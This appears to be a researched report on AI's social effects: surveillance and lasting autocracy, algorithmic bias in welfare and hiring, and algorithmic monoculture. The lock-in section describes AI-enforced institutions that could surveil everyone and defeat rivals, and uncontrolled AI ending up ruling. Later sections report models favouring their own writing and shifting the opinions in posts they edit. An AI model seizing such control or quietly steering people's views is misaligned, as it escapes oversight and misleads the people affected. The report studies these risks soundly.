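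The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of the four versions of the analysis. It also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found that police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This finding bears more directly on the leverage argument, because a patrol officer can warn a neighbour or refuse an order. A government that replaces patrol officers with software needs fewer people to cooperate.

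Repression also helped the industry. Two years after winning their first contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, than they otherwise would have. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Carvalho cites a companion study by the same researchers, which found that China was selling surveillance AI to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

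These data end in 2020, before language models made it cheap to analyse people's writing as well as their movements. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned users with apparent links to Chinese government entities who had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring social media. The requests are evidence that officials want such systems, but not that the systems exist or would reduce protest.

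### Could such rule last?

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, officials fell out, soldiers changed sides, the economy failed or a foreign army invaded. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes, and that an institution run by such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

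The first requirement is to preserve the goals. Later generations can reinterpret a constitution, so an institution could instead store copies of an AI system that understood its founders' intentions and consult those copies about each new situation. Digital error correction would keep the copies identical, and storing them in many places would protect them from local disasters.

The AI that did the daily work might still change as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state or have several of them vote on important decisions. If three systems each have a 1 per cent chance of making a wrong decision, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five systems, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. However, copies of the same system would probably share many mistakes, which voting would not correct.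 Finnveden and co-authors therefore suggest using systems with somewhat different experiences and testing them in simulations.

Finally, the institution would have to defeat its enemies. If it controlled most of the world's economy, it could produce loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents, and it would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons or forming a rival power.

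Each of these steps depends on strong assumptions. Developers would first have to learn how to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody can do yet. If they failed but kept building more capable systems, AI that no human group controlled might end up ruling. The claim about millions of years also depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and help it defend itself. A junta in one country would still have foreign rivals, and its own members might turn their AI systems against one another.

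Finnveden and co-authors argue only that such stability would be feasible. They accept that few people might want an institution that even its founders could never change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, describes several mechanisms that could have extremely lasting effects, including AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power. Its author thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but isn't very confident that these events will occur.

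A dystopia does not have to last nearly that long. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, through two successions and a famine, with the help of human guards and informers. If AI made it even harder for such a regime's guards to defect, several more generations could spend their whole lives under that regime. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that stability can also protect good institutions. The same methods could enforce a rule that people must make the most important decisions democratically.

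### Acting while voters still have power

Citizens of democracies still have leverage, and they could use it now to pass laws that protect them later. These laws could spread ownership of AI, limit how the police use it and require human approval for military orders. Carvalho wants competition authorities to prevent companies from accumulating too much economic control, even where consumers get low prices. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, and advises rich countries other than the United States to develop their own AI.

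Voters might miss the right moment to act, though. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so people could feel prosperous just before losing their bargaining power. Governments might also find it harder to act later. Carvalho expects that mass unemployment would reduce income-tax revenue just as more people needed support, which would leave governments dependent on AI companies for money.

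Political rights don't depend entirely on economic usefulness. Most pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor serve in the military, yet they have the same votes as everyone else and receive a large share of public spending. This is good evidence that institutions can protect people the economy doesn't need, but it isn't conclusive. Pensioners have working children, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. A fully automated economy would have no large group of workers to take the side of the people it didn't need.

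Courts and constitutions can also restrain people who are much richer or better armed than any judge, because officials, police officers and soldiers generally obey their rulings. When the court removed South Korea's president, he left office because the rest of the state accepted the decision. If AI systems took over the work of those officials, the courts' power would depend largely on whether the systems obeyed them or the president when the two disagreed. A constitution could specify in advance which to obey, but this would work only if someone other than the president could check how the systems behaved.

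Trammell and Patel reply that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and AI could give many more people the ability to do great damage. In principle, a society could turn some of this destructive power into a recognised say over laws and resources. They compare democracy to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work and now have to get at the gym. Democracy might likewise need deliberate effort once it was no longer a by-product of the economy.

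The comparison with fitness is helpful, but the power to destroy seems a poor basis for equal rights. It would favour those most willing to carry out their threats, and one person's mistake could kill many others. It would also give governments a strong reason to watch everybody, which is how the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would stay in power. Trammell and Patel hope that people could share enough of this power to demand a say without being able to cause a global catastrophe, but they do not explain how. Their other suggestion, to redistribute capital and not just the income from it, would give people some power without requiring them to threaten anyone.

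## How do AI systems come to treat groups of people unfairly?

Employers, hospitals and welfare offices already use AI to help decide whom to interview, treat or investigate. These decisions shape people's chances in life, and they can be unfair even if nobody wants them to be.

### Where the bias comes in

Developers usually build such a system by collecting records of past cases, choosing an outcome to predict, and training the system to find patterns that predict it. Bias can enter at each of these steps, and when people act on the predictions.

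Training data may include too few examples from some groups. If 95 per cent of the examples come from one group, training mostly rewards the system for being accurate about that group. African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections of training text, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). This is partly because developers' filters remove it disproportionately often. The paper also cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in this dialect.

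More data won't help if the system is predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), a well-known study, examined commercial software used in American health care to pick out patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

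The software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed a problem. The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, but Obermeyer and colleagues considered the algorithm typical of an approach that affected millions of patients.

Records can also preserve past discrimination. If officials have wrongly accused one group more often than others, their files will make that group look less honest, and a system that learns from the files will repeat the mistake. Deleting race or nationality from the data may not help, because a person's postcode or language can reveal much the same information.

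Finally, a system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 10 per cent of the claims in each group contain errors. An agency checks 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second, and finds 20 errors and 10. If the system treats every unchecked claim as correct, the first group will seem to make twice as many errors. The agency might then spend all 300 checks on that group. It would find 30 errors there and none in the second group, so the new records would seem to confirm that the first group makes more errors. To avoid this, the agency could compare error rates only among the people it has checked, where the rate is 10 per cent in both groups, and continue to check some people at random.

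A prediction can help make itself true. Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of credit scores in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*. A person with a poor score may have to pay more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with accurate records, a system usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. This was the problem in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. *Fair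 prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that in such cases, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups can't also be equally likely to misclassify people who don't reoffend and people who do, whichever group they belong to.

The result links four quantities. The base rate is the share of a group who will reoffend. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk rating who really will reoffend, and sensitivity is the share of future reoffenders who get that rating. The false-positive rate is the share of people who will not reoffend but get a high-risk rating anyway. For any group:

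false-positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In this example, each group has 1,000 people, and precision and sensitivity are both 80 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
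| Of these, rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but someone who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A as in group B. A court could equalise the false-positive rates only by letting precision or sensitivity differ between the groups.

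In the COMPAS data, which came from one Florida county, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. If the tool had equal precision and sensitivity for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual gap was larger because the tool also identified a greater share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants.

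*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for fairly scoring the risk that someone will reoffend. A score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent risk in every group. People who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The proof applies whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores.

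This doesn't excuse every difference between groups. Some systems are inaccurate, and a more accurate one could reduce several gaps at once. The base rates may also be wrong. Reoffending data generally record new arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates results from discrimination.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers have long tested employers by sending out applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on fourteen language models, using real American job postings. Each model decided whether to offer phone interviews to 24,024 pairs of candidates, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair.

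GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine preferences are no longer clear after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear preference by race or gender.

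Gao and colleagues think later training first overcorrected the original bias and then moved closer to neutrality. But a model that is neutral in a simple test may not be neutral in real use. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that adding realistic details about the job could produce gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even when the model had instructions to avoid bias.

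The results also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. On a salary of $60,000, that is roughly $600 to $1,700 a year.

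Part of this gap came from wording, because the men's versions used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave a higher pay estimate when the name, title and pronouns were male, but only one of four did so when acting as a senior recruiter. An employer could therefore use a model that invites slightly more women to interviews but suggests paying them less, and an audit of the invitations alone would not detect the difference in pay.

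### Prejudice against a dialect

Dialect is a less obvious clue to race than names, which developers know auditors will test. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English or standard American English without mentioning race. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When the crime was murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others.

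GPT-4, the newest model in that study, produced only positive descriptions when the researchers asked it directly about African Americans. Training with human feedback had improved such models' explicit statements about race but had no clear effect on their judgments of the dialect.

Newer models are still prejudiced against African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models called the writer of a short introduction hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the introduction was in African American English. All 19 models showed this gap, and it was statistically significant in 14. In a separate experiment, the same models rated people with Black names as more hireable by 3.1 points, so an audit that changed only the names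 would have found no prejudice against Black applicants.

The 30.5-point figure probably overstates the effect on ordinary job applications. It comes from 15 pairs of texts that Törnberg wrote with many features of the dialect, whereas applicants often write more formally. The prejudice could matter more when a system reads chat messages or transcripts of speech.

Dialect bias may also matter more when a system ranks people against each other. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three older models rate pairs of tweets that had the same meaning but were in different dialects. The models rated them for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects generally grew when a model saw both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap (the average difference divided by how much it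 varies) was 52 per cent larger on average. The researchers then trained another model to score both dialects equally, which narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

None of these studies tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, so the prejudice may be smaller in the best models of late 2026. Törnberg's results suggest that doing well on tests that use names would not be enough to show this.

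### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software much simpler than transformative AI has already done serious harm. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a system that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the system counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials then investigated the parents with high scores.

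The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The authority suspended their benefits and ordered them to repay debts that sometimes reached six figures. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that many families fell into poverty, couples separated and some parents killed themselves. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

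The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The tax office also had a secret list of 270,000 suspected fraudsters. DutchNews (2022) reported that the reasons for suspicion included a second nationality and donations to mosques, and that the government had admitted institutional racism at the tax office.

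The algorithm was only partly responsible. People chose to use nationality as a risk factor and to keep demanding the money for years. The software made their suspicions look like a neutral calculation and allowed them to act on those suspicions nationwide. Many of the parents were poor and had little chance of finding out why the authority had singled them out.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

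Amsterdam wanted to avoid these problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a system to replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, used 15 pieces of information that did not include gender, nationality or age, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. In March 2022, the recipients' council said the city should stop because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

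The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations, so Smart Check learned from the judgments of the caseworkers it would replace. Its first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The results in the table show how much depends on the definition of fairness. They come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that obtained them.

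| Smart Check's first version | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The system was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last. This is the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute, since the figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications actually needed investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones.

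The city chose the second measure to spread needless investigations evenly. In training, it then gave less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants with real problems and more weight to those without problems, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the bias by nationality, but the gap between parents and people without children grew, which the city had not checked for.

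When Smart Check began screening real applicants in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The system now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city ended the pilot that November, after screening nearly 1,600 applications and spending about €500,000.

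The system flagged far too many applicants because more than half the cases in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. A higher threshold for flagging people could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Part of it could be chance, given the small number of applications, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the tests.

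### Are people any fairer?

Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the system, found this hard to accept, and the consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

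Human bias is well documented. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and little change over time. In one American experiment with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found almost exactly the same gap for GPT-3.5. They call GPT-3.5 worse than employers because they compare it with the experiment's 1.6-point estimate, which adjusts for employer and occupation. Most later models had smaller gaps, and none clearly favoured White names.

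Algorithms are also easier to test than people. Researchers can show a model the same candidate twice with only the name changed, and repeat this thousands of times, whereas a human recruiter would soon notice. Correcting an algorithm can also be quick, and easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the health-care algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify a fairer target for such a system from the records of only 1,024 patients.

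The health-care case was unusually simple because one wrong target caused the problem and a better one was available. In Amsterdam, the correction for one group made things worse for another. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that a system might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or only those in certain postcodes. More accurate predictions can also widen the gaps between groups, as machine learning did in research on credit markets that Gao and colleagues cite.

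Testing for bias also requires access to the algorithm and someone willing to check it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare algorithm disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own for bias. Journalists had to fight for more than a year to get the material for some of these investigations. In such cases the algorithm is hardly easier to examine than a caseworker, and a mistake in it can affect every applicant at once, or applicants at many institutions that use the same system. The case for replacing biased officials with algorithms is strong only where someone independent compares the two and can stop the worse one from being used.

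### The law in late 2026

Discrimination law generally covers both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Indirect discrimination is especially important for AI because systems like the health-care software can disadvantage a group without using any information about race.

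In the United States, people who believe an algorithm has discriminated against them rely mainly on civil-rights laws that predate the technology. Gao and colleagues describe the most important current case, against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true. If the applicants win, companies that supply hiring software may be held responsible for its effects, along with the employers who use it.

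In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, so they have become less likely to bring such cases. The order did not stop private lawsuits. Some local rules go further than federal law. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions since July 2023.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so providers must assess whether their systems meet the Act's requirements and keep monitoring them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The EU's older anti-discrimination laws apply in the meantime.

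Some critics think audits are the wrong remedy for welfare systems. Amnesty International wants governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in scoring people for fraud or crime. NL Times (2026) reported that a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because it risks discrimination. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, has already ruled out using AI again to evaluate applications. De Zwart suggests the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied for them.

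## What happens when the same few biased systems decide everywhere?

Smart Check could misjudge people only in Amsterdam. If every city and bank used the same system, the people it misjudged would get the same wrong answer wherever they went. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many institutions making decisions with the same or very similar systems. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. In hiring, a partial monoculture already exists. In May 2023, more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

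### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they share one model, all ten reject the same people, and one good applicant in five gets no offer anywhere. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference.

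This matters even if the employers use different models. Suppose a tenth of good applicants are unusual in some way, such as having a long career gap, and every employer's system rejects these people 90 per cent of the time. The systems reject other good applicants about 12 per cent of the time, so the overall error rate is still 20 per cent. About 3.5 per cent of good applicants, or one in 29, are now rejected by all ten employers.

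In an influential 2022 paper, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an employer who rejects somebody for a silly reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, has not necessarily wronged them, because employers have no general duty to choose people by sensible criteria. But when one system replaces a thousand recruiters, its quirks apply everywhere, and a person can lose access to a whole field of work. In their view, harm on that scale needs a justification, and an accidental pattern in the training data does not provide one. A system could meet the usual fairness criteria and still misjudge the same individuals every time, because those criteria compare groups.

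### A better algorithm with worse results

Monoculture can also make hiring less accurate overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. The employers choose in random order, and each can use either its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

In this example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any employer. An employer using their own judgment ranks the candidates correctly half the time and randomly otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53 per cent of the time and randomly otherwise. The table shows the average value of the person an employer hires.

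| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own judgment | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 64.7 | 63.3 |

An employer gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, but if both use it, each gets 63.3 instead of the 63.5 it would get if both judged independently. An employer that hires second may notice a good candidate whom the first overlooked if it makes its own judgment, but with a shared ranking it takes the next name on the list.

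Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two fairly mild conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. The employer that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the example is under half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Who bears the mistakes matters more to the question of dystopia than how much average quality falls.

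### Do real systems reject the same people?

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees had played the games. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest. The company reused a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

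Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent, or one in 25, were not recommended for any of them. The models turned down about 42 per cent of applications on average. If those decisions had been independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would have been turned down for all ten jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that did not all use the same vendor. Total rejection was about as common as expected if the companies decided independently. The comparison is limited because the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ more and even independent recruiters would tend to agree about the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues also could not measure how well the rejected pymetrics applicants would have done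 the jobs, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

When pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

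The records also showed wider racial gaps in some positions than in the overall totals. American regulators may investigate when a group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, which passes that test. But in 10.6 per cent of individual positions, the rate for Black applicants fell below that threshold, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

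Employers who buy language models from different companies may still get similar judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

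Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rank real résumés. If 20 employers each ranked applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models instead, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these people were presumably a poor fit for the job.

Systems may fail the same people partly because they share training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by Bommasani and co-authors, found that training systems on the same data reliably made these shared failures more common, but that building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

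In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants, and the researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models harsher on older applicants. Afterwards, the models excluded 20.1 per cent of applicants over 40 and 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

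### Who loses when the number of jobs is fixed?

If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use ninety different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. Someone rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by all of them, because the runner-up at one company may be the best person still available to the next. A shared algorithm could also make discrimination easier to detect, since a single ranking would explain every outcome.

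Kim and colleagues found some advantages for applicants when they simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When every employer used the same model, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the highest-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of being hired when employers shared a model, but made it seven times higher when they chose at random. Random hiring would therefore favour people with the time to send many applications.

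This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it doesn't apply when the number of places isn't fixed. Banks can reject every applicant a credit model rates badly, and a welfare office can investigate everyone its system flags. In those cases, shared mistakes can increase the number of people harmed.

The answer is also weaker over time. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a decent algorithm would consider recent work and new qualifications, so the same people need not lose every year. But a person without a job has no recent work to show. If unemployed people have a 30 per cent chance of finding work each year, about 3 per cent of them will still be out of work after ten years. If the chance is 5 per cent, about 60 per cent will be. The unemployment rate could be the same in both cases, but in the second, mostly the same people would remain unemployed.

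### A preference for text written by AI

People can also be at a disadvantage just because they write without AI. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between products, one described by a person and one by an AI. The fullest results are from the later published version, which Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Every model chose the product with GPT-4's description between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it only 36 per cent of the time. The evidence was less clear for summaries of scientific papers, because human judges in the earlier version also tended to prefer GPT-4's summaries, which may have been better.

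Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar preference in hiring. They had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés written before generative AI was common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés were rewritten by the same model the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

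If models favour AI text in general, applicants can remove most of the disadvantage by using a free chatbot. But if each model favours its own writing, applicants have to guess which one the employer uses and may have to pay for it. Żatuchin found that models favoured their own text over other models' by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own résumés to those of some other models, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference for its own over other models'.

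Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of AI writing help to a tax on taking part in the market. The tax is low for now, because more than a billion people already use chatbots, and it would fall mainly on those who can't or don't want to use them. It could become much higher if companies reserved their best models for a few customers and those models also made the decisions. But employers can reduce the bias quite easily. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17 to 63 per cent by telling the model to ignore who had written a résumé, or by letting smaller models vote as well.

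### Do models value some lives more than others?

Hospitals and emergency services might one day use AI to decide whom to help first. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether their choices fitted a single utility function, which gives every outcome a score. More capable models made choices that fitted better. These scores imply exchange rates between lives. If a model is indifferent between saving one person in one country and two in another, it values the first person's life twice as much as each of the other two. The paper reported that models valued people from different countries unequally.

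These are answers to hypothetical questions, and later studies of related decisions give some reason to think they may depend on the wording. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments vary with the language of the question and only partly match the values of the people who speak it. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models and found that racial bias was about twice as large in English as in Mandarin, while gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin.

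The bias also differs between models. In the moral dilemmas used in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 decided against Hispanic people 15.8 percentage points more often than in their favour. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was 4.1 points, and that model favoured Muslims by 7.3 points.

Models therefore seem unlikely to have one fixed ranking of human lives. That is only partly reassuring, because an institution that buys a finished product uses the same instructions for every case. A bias that disappears when a researcher rephrases the question could still affect every patient if a thousand hospitals used the same wording.

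### Could AI make mistaken beliefs permanent?

People learn from AI systems, and developers train later systems on what people write. A mistaken belief, for example that one group is less capable than another, could circulate in this way until it seemed well supported. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu and co-authors, models the process. People and an AI update their beliefs using evidence and each other's opinions, but some of what they hear is their own earlier opinion coming back to them. The belief becomes trapped when

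(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of agents, and the two λs measure how much the people trust the AI and how much the AI trusts them. With 101 agents, the threshold is reached when both levels of trust are 0.1. In simulations just below the threshold, at 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.1, every simulation settled on a false value.

With a million agents, the product of the two levels of trust would only have to exceed about one in a million. But an AI that learns from a million people presumably gives each very little weight, so it is hard to tell whether a real society is above the threshold.

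There is some direct evidence for one part of the loop. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to improve people's social media posts and found that it shifted the opinions in them. The posts became more favourable to every topic in the study except atheism. The shift on abortion weakened and even reversed as the text before the request became more conservative. To complete the loop, readers would also have to change their minds, and later models would have to learn from the altered posts. This could happen without anyone intending it, unlike a ruler's enforcement of one set of values.

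### How far is this from a caste society?

A caste is a rank that people keep for life and pass on to their children. Shared bias could produce a caste only through several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What is still an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions use the same few systems | Widespread use of a few vendors in American hiring | Lending, housing and welfare will follow |
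| The systems reject the same people | Shared rejections at one vendor and in simulations | Many of these people were good candidates |
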